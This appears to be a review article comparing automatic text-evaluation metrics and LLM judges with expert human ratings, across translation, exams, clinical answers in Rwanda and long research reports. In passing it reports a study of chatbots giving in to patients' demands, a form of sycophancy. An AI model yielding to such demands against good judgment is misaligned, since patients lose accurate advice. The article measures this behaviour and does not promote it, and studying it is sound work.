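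Word endings are the likely reason. The Slovak for "in Bratislava" is "v Bratislave". "Bratislave" scores 0.86 on chrF against the reference "Bratislava", and zero on a metric that matches whole words. But chrF also rewards wrong names that are spelled like the right one: "Slovenia" scores 0.31 against "Slovakia".

Czech and Icelandic also have many word endings, yet chrF did no better than BLEU on translations into either language. Eigler and colleagues point out that English-to-Czech systems are all good by now, which makes them hard to rank. The length of the text may matter too. A one-word answer with a different ending from the reference gets no credit from a word-matching metric. In a long passage, nearly every translation has some endings that differ from the reference, so good and bad translations lose about the same number of points. COMET did better than either metric, with 0.39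 for Czech and 0.47 for Icelandic.

chrF's handling of word endings can't be its only advantage, though. English has few such endings, yet in older results reported by Zhang and colleagues for translations into English, chrF beat sentence-level BLEU for five of six source languages, by up to 0.10.

Eigler and colleagues mainly wanted to find a substitute for human ratings. They had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase to a fluent but false version, and checked whether each metric's score fell as the damage increased. On the Czech questions, chrF's correlation with the level of damage reached 0.53 (with the sign reversed, so higher is better), while BLEU's ranged from −0.30 to 0.13.

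On the Czech questions, this test's ranking of the metrics correlated with human raters' ranking at up to 0.96. For translation into Czech and Icelandic, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.51, so it can't replace raters for every task.

When a developer reports only averages, the choice between BLEU and chrF may matter less than how the program combines results across sentences. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found that the two metrics correlated with each other at 0.77 when each pooled its counts over the whole test set, and at 0.88 and 0.93 under two alternatives to pooling.

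### Token matching or one embedding for the whole text?

Matching tokens has often worked better than comparing a single embedding of each whole text. MoverScore did far better than sentence embeddings on the German exam solutions (0.85 against 0.32), and BERTScore precision did too on the hotel highlights (0.58 against 0.12).

Ru and colleagues found the reverse, with embedding similarity ahead of BERTScore. Whole-text embeddings also do well on single sentences. *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures* (2023) compared metrics with human ratings of how similar two sentences were in meaning, rather than ratings of quality. Sentence-BERT's scores rose fairly steadily with the human ratings, while BERTScore's were widely scattered and had a correlation of only 0.53. A model trained to predict the human ratings did best.

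BERTScore's narrow range makes its individual scores hard to interpret. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) tests language models on Greek exams, and the models' average BERTScores were all between 64 and 71 percent. An LLM judge gave Llama-8B 31 percent on one of the two exams and Gemma-4-26B 83 percent on the other, but their BERTScores were 66 and 69 percent. One completely wrong mathematics answer got a BERTScore of 70 percent, about the average for that exam.

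BERTScore can rank systems even though its scores fall in a narrow range. On *BenGER*'s published exams, BERTScore's ranking of the 12 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the LLM judge's ranking, the highest of any metric. People did not grade those solutions, so this shows only agreement with another automatic method.

Newer embedding models look better. In Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues' test on writing feedback, OpenAI's large model correlated at 0.67 with the raters' scores, while older models stayed below 0.3. But these raters, too, scored similarity rather than quality. If similarity in meaning correlated at 0.6 with the quality of the feedback, and nothing else linked the metric to quality, the newer model would correlate with quality at 0.40 and the older ones at less than 0.18. That would be a real gain, but most of the variation in quality would remain unexplained.

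### Learned metrics on unfamiliar text

COMET's good results for Czech and Icelandic are on translation, the task it was trained for. A learned metric can fail badly on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) tested BEM, a BERT model trained to recognise whether two answers to a question are equivalent. Three annotators who knew the subject graded the answers from 1 to 5 while able to see the reference.

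BEM's Spearman correlation with these grades was 0.74 on questions about books and 0.70 on questions about films, but only 0.21 on Italian questions about asset management. The correlation for the RAGAS measure of correctness, which uses a language model to compare claims, fell less with GPT-4 Turbo as that model, from 0.67 on books and 0.78 on films to 0.53 on asset management. With GPT-3.5, it fell to 0.05. Each set had only 50 questions, but the drops are too large for chance alone to explain.

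Learned metrics can also overrate systems that developers have tuned to score well on them, as happened at WMT in 2025.

### LLM judges and Rwandan clinicians

The most detailed test of where LLM judges go wrong is a study from Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026). Five language models and local clinicians gave about 3,000 answers to 524 clinical questions from community health workers.

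Six other Rwandan clinicians worked in two groups. In each group, two rated every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and a third led a discussion whenever their ratings differed by more than a point. Five language models then rated the same answers, using the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95 percent probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

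| Judge | Criteria with equivalent scores, of 11 | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | too harsh on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | too lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | mixed |

This test compares average scores, not rankings, but the judges' rankings weren't close to the clinicians' either. Kendall tau averaged 0.24 between a judge and a clinician, 0.37 between two clinicians and 0.51 between two judges. The discussions removed all the large disagreements, which probably raised the figure for clinicians.

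The judges did worst on demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. Except for GPT-5, the judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content. They weren't too lenient about omissions, so they seem to be better at noticing missing content than irrelevant content.

All five judges are models from 2025, and Williams and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt simple. A newer model, or a prompt that included Rwandan clinical guidelines, might do better.

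### Narrow questions

Language model judges agree more closely with experts when the question is specific. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) asked ten models whether particular key facts appeared in clinical summaries and combined their answers into one verdict. The combined verdict agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does show that the models were not much worse than one physician.

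In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labeled 95 simulated conversations by whether a chatbot had given in to a patient's demand. The panel agreed with the physicians at kappas of 0.96 and 0.94, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.94. However, the panel never used a third label, for chatbots that avoided the issue, which one physician applied to 5 percent of the conversations and the other to 11 percent.

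LLM judges can also do well on broader ratings. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared an LLM jury with panels of experts who had scored hospital diagnoses. The jury's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, while a second human panel reached only 0.40 and 0.29. The second panel scored only 30 cases, so the 95 percent interval around its 0.40 runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. Even so, an LLM judge that disagrees with one group of experts isn't necessarily worse than another group of experts would be.

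*MedHELM* (2025), a large medical benchmark, relies on an LLM jury that it checked against 20 clinicians. It keeps ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary measures because they match clinical judgment poorly.

### Long research reports

Reports several thousand words long are harder for both people and models to judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores computer science reports. The model checks how much of the expected content a report covers, whether its paragraphs are relevant, and whether its citations support its claims. The final score is the average of four such measures. Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time.

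For pairs of reports, the benchmark's score agreed with an expert's preference 51.6 percent of the time, counting ties as a third outcome. Two experts agreed with each other 55.0 percent of the time. The score therefore predicted an expert's preference nearly as well as a second expert did, but neither was reliable. Kendall tau was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for systems.

Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with several Gemini, Claude and GPT models as the judge, and agreement stayed between 51.5 and 57.1 percent. Some experts cared most about citations and others about relevance, so a single score can't match all of them.

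Hwang and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges resemble researchers with general knowledge of a field more than specialists in the exact topic. Experts agreed with the score on 65.0 percent of 60 pairs when they chose questions in or near their own field, and on 57.3 percent of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. With so few pairs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

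A 2026 competition at NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation conference, gave judges a similar task, with more favourable results. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 640 reports by four research systems, with a median length of about 9,600 tokens. Teams submitted methods for scoring the reports. The organisers calculated the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the human scores for each question, then averaged the correlations.

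| Quality | Best entry | Best plain LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Insight | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Instruction following | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Readability | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Two features of the competition made it easier than it looks. First, the organisers deliberately varied the prompts to produce reports of different quality, which widened the range of scores. Second, for every criterion except readability, people corrected scores proposed by a language model, and the corrected scores are likely to agree better with other models' scores. Readability, which people scored from scratch, had the lowest correlation, though instruction following was nearly as low.

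Judges may also be worse at grading text by language models than text by people, which is a problem when they're used to test a model. In *BenGER*, the judge's correlation with the human grades was lower on the models' solutions than on the human-written ones. The judge passed the Alternative Annotator Test on the human-written solutions, where it matched or beat three of the five graders, but it matched or beat none of them on the models' solutions. Both test results are uncertain because each grader had scored at most 21 solutions.

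### Does the judge need a reference?

A reference helps weak judges most. In the rare-disease study, GPT-4 lost little without one, but smaller open models lost a lot.

| Judge | With reference, rho | Without reference, rho |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A model with little information about a rare disease can check an answer by comparing it with a good reference answer. References help stronger models less, because those models already have more of the relevant information. This suggests that references will matter less as models improve, except where the facts aren't public, such as a company's holiday rules.

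Oro and colleagues report a much larger benefit from using a reference. On questions about books and films, the RAGAS correctness measure, which uses a reference, correlated with human grades at 0.67 to 0.79, while measures without a reference reached 0.15 to 0.57. But the measures without a reference scored whether an answer was relevant to the question, and a wrong answer can be relevant, so the comparison overstates how much the reference helped.

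### Length, family and cost

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, so a judge is biased towards length only if it favours longer answers more than people do. In the Rwandan study, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, but by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, although the judges were prompted to ignore length. Claude's average scores were the closest to the clinicians', but it had the second-largest length bias, so a developer who used it to compare two systems could end up choosing the wordier one.

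Zhao and colleagues found no such bias. Their judges' scores correlated with answer length at 0.16 or less, about the same as the physicians' scores did. The bias may therefore depend on the judge, the criteria and how much the answers differ in length.

Evidence that judges favour their own family of models is weaker. In Rwanda, Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own family, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as high. The clinicians' odds were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians. These figures don't separate favouritism from differences in quality, and local clinicians may well have written better answers for Rwanda.

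In the rare-disease study, Gemma 3 scored Gemma 2's answers 0.85 points higher than the physicians did. That gap alone is misleading as evidence of favouritism, because Gemma 3 scored all six models higher than the physicians did. Its excess for Gemma 2 was still 0.28 points above its average excess for the other five, but GPT-4o, which isn't a Gemma model, overrated Gemma 2 relative to the others by almost the same amount (0.29). Something about Gemma 2's answers seems to have led both judges to overrate them.

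LLM judges cost far more than BLEU but far less than experts. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians $9.17 per answer, and their most expensive LLM judge, Claude, cost about $0.12. In the rare-disease study, GPT-4 took 1.7 seconds and cost less than a cent per answer.

An inexpensive judge can match experts less closely in some languages than in others. When Williams and colleagues switched from English to Kinyarwanda, the gap between the judge's scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.05 for Claude, but shrank for GPT-OSS.

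An LLM judge can also give the same answer different scores. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer 50 times. The scores were mostly stable, but one answer about whether a disease is hereditary, which the physicians had given a 5, got a 5 in 52 percent of the runs and a 1 in 34 percent.

### Is a combination better than the best single metric?

Averaging two metrics helps if they are about equally good and make different mistakes. If each correlates with the ratings at r and with the other metric at c, and both are put on the same scale first, their average correlates with the ratings at

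$$r_{\text{average}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

If two metrics each correlate with expert ratings at 0.40 and with each other at 0.30, their average correlates with the ratings at 0.50. If they correlate with each other at 0.93, as BLEU and chrF did under one way of combining sentences, the average reaches only 0.41. Adding more overlap metrics to an average therefore does little to improve its correlation with expert ratings.

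Averaging a strong metric with a weak one can predict expert ratings less well than the strong metric alone. For example, if a judge correlates with the ratings at 0.76, BERTScore correlates with them at 0.41, and the two correlate with each other at 0.40, their plain average would correlate with the ratings at 0.70. The best possible weights would give a correlation of only 0.77, and finding them would require expert ratings.

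Combining metrics has helped when they measured different things. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the average of the four measures agreed with the experts on 51.6 percent of pairs, compared with 47.3 percent for the best single measure. The NTCIR team that did best on readability added a statistical model of the reports' structure to its LLM judge's scores. The team with the best overall result used a single judge, but averaged its scores over two orders of the grading criteria, because reversing the order changed the scores far more than repeating the run.

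Juries of several models have had mixed results. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found its ten-model jury clearly better than any single member. In Rwanda, a jury that weighted all five models equally matched the clinicians on only one criterion, while Claude alone matched them on four. The best jury matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it would probably do worse on new answers. At NTCIR, one team used four judges to compare reports for insight and reached a correlation of 0.36, while a single plain judge reached 0.63.

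A jury can't correct mistakes that its members share, such as failing to notice demographic bias. A majority vote can also make rare problems harder to detect. If three judges each recognise an evasive reply 30 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority will recognise it only 22 percent of the time. That may be why the panel in *SycoEval-EM* never reported an evasive reply.
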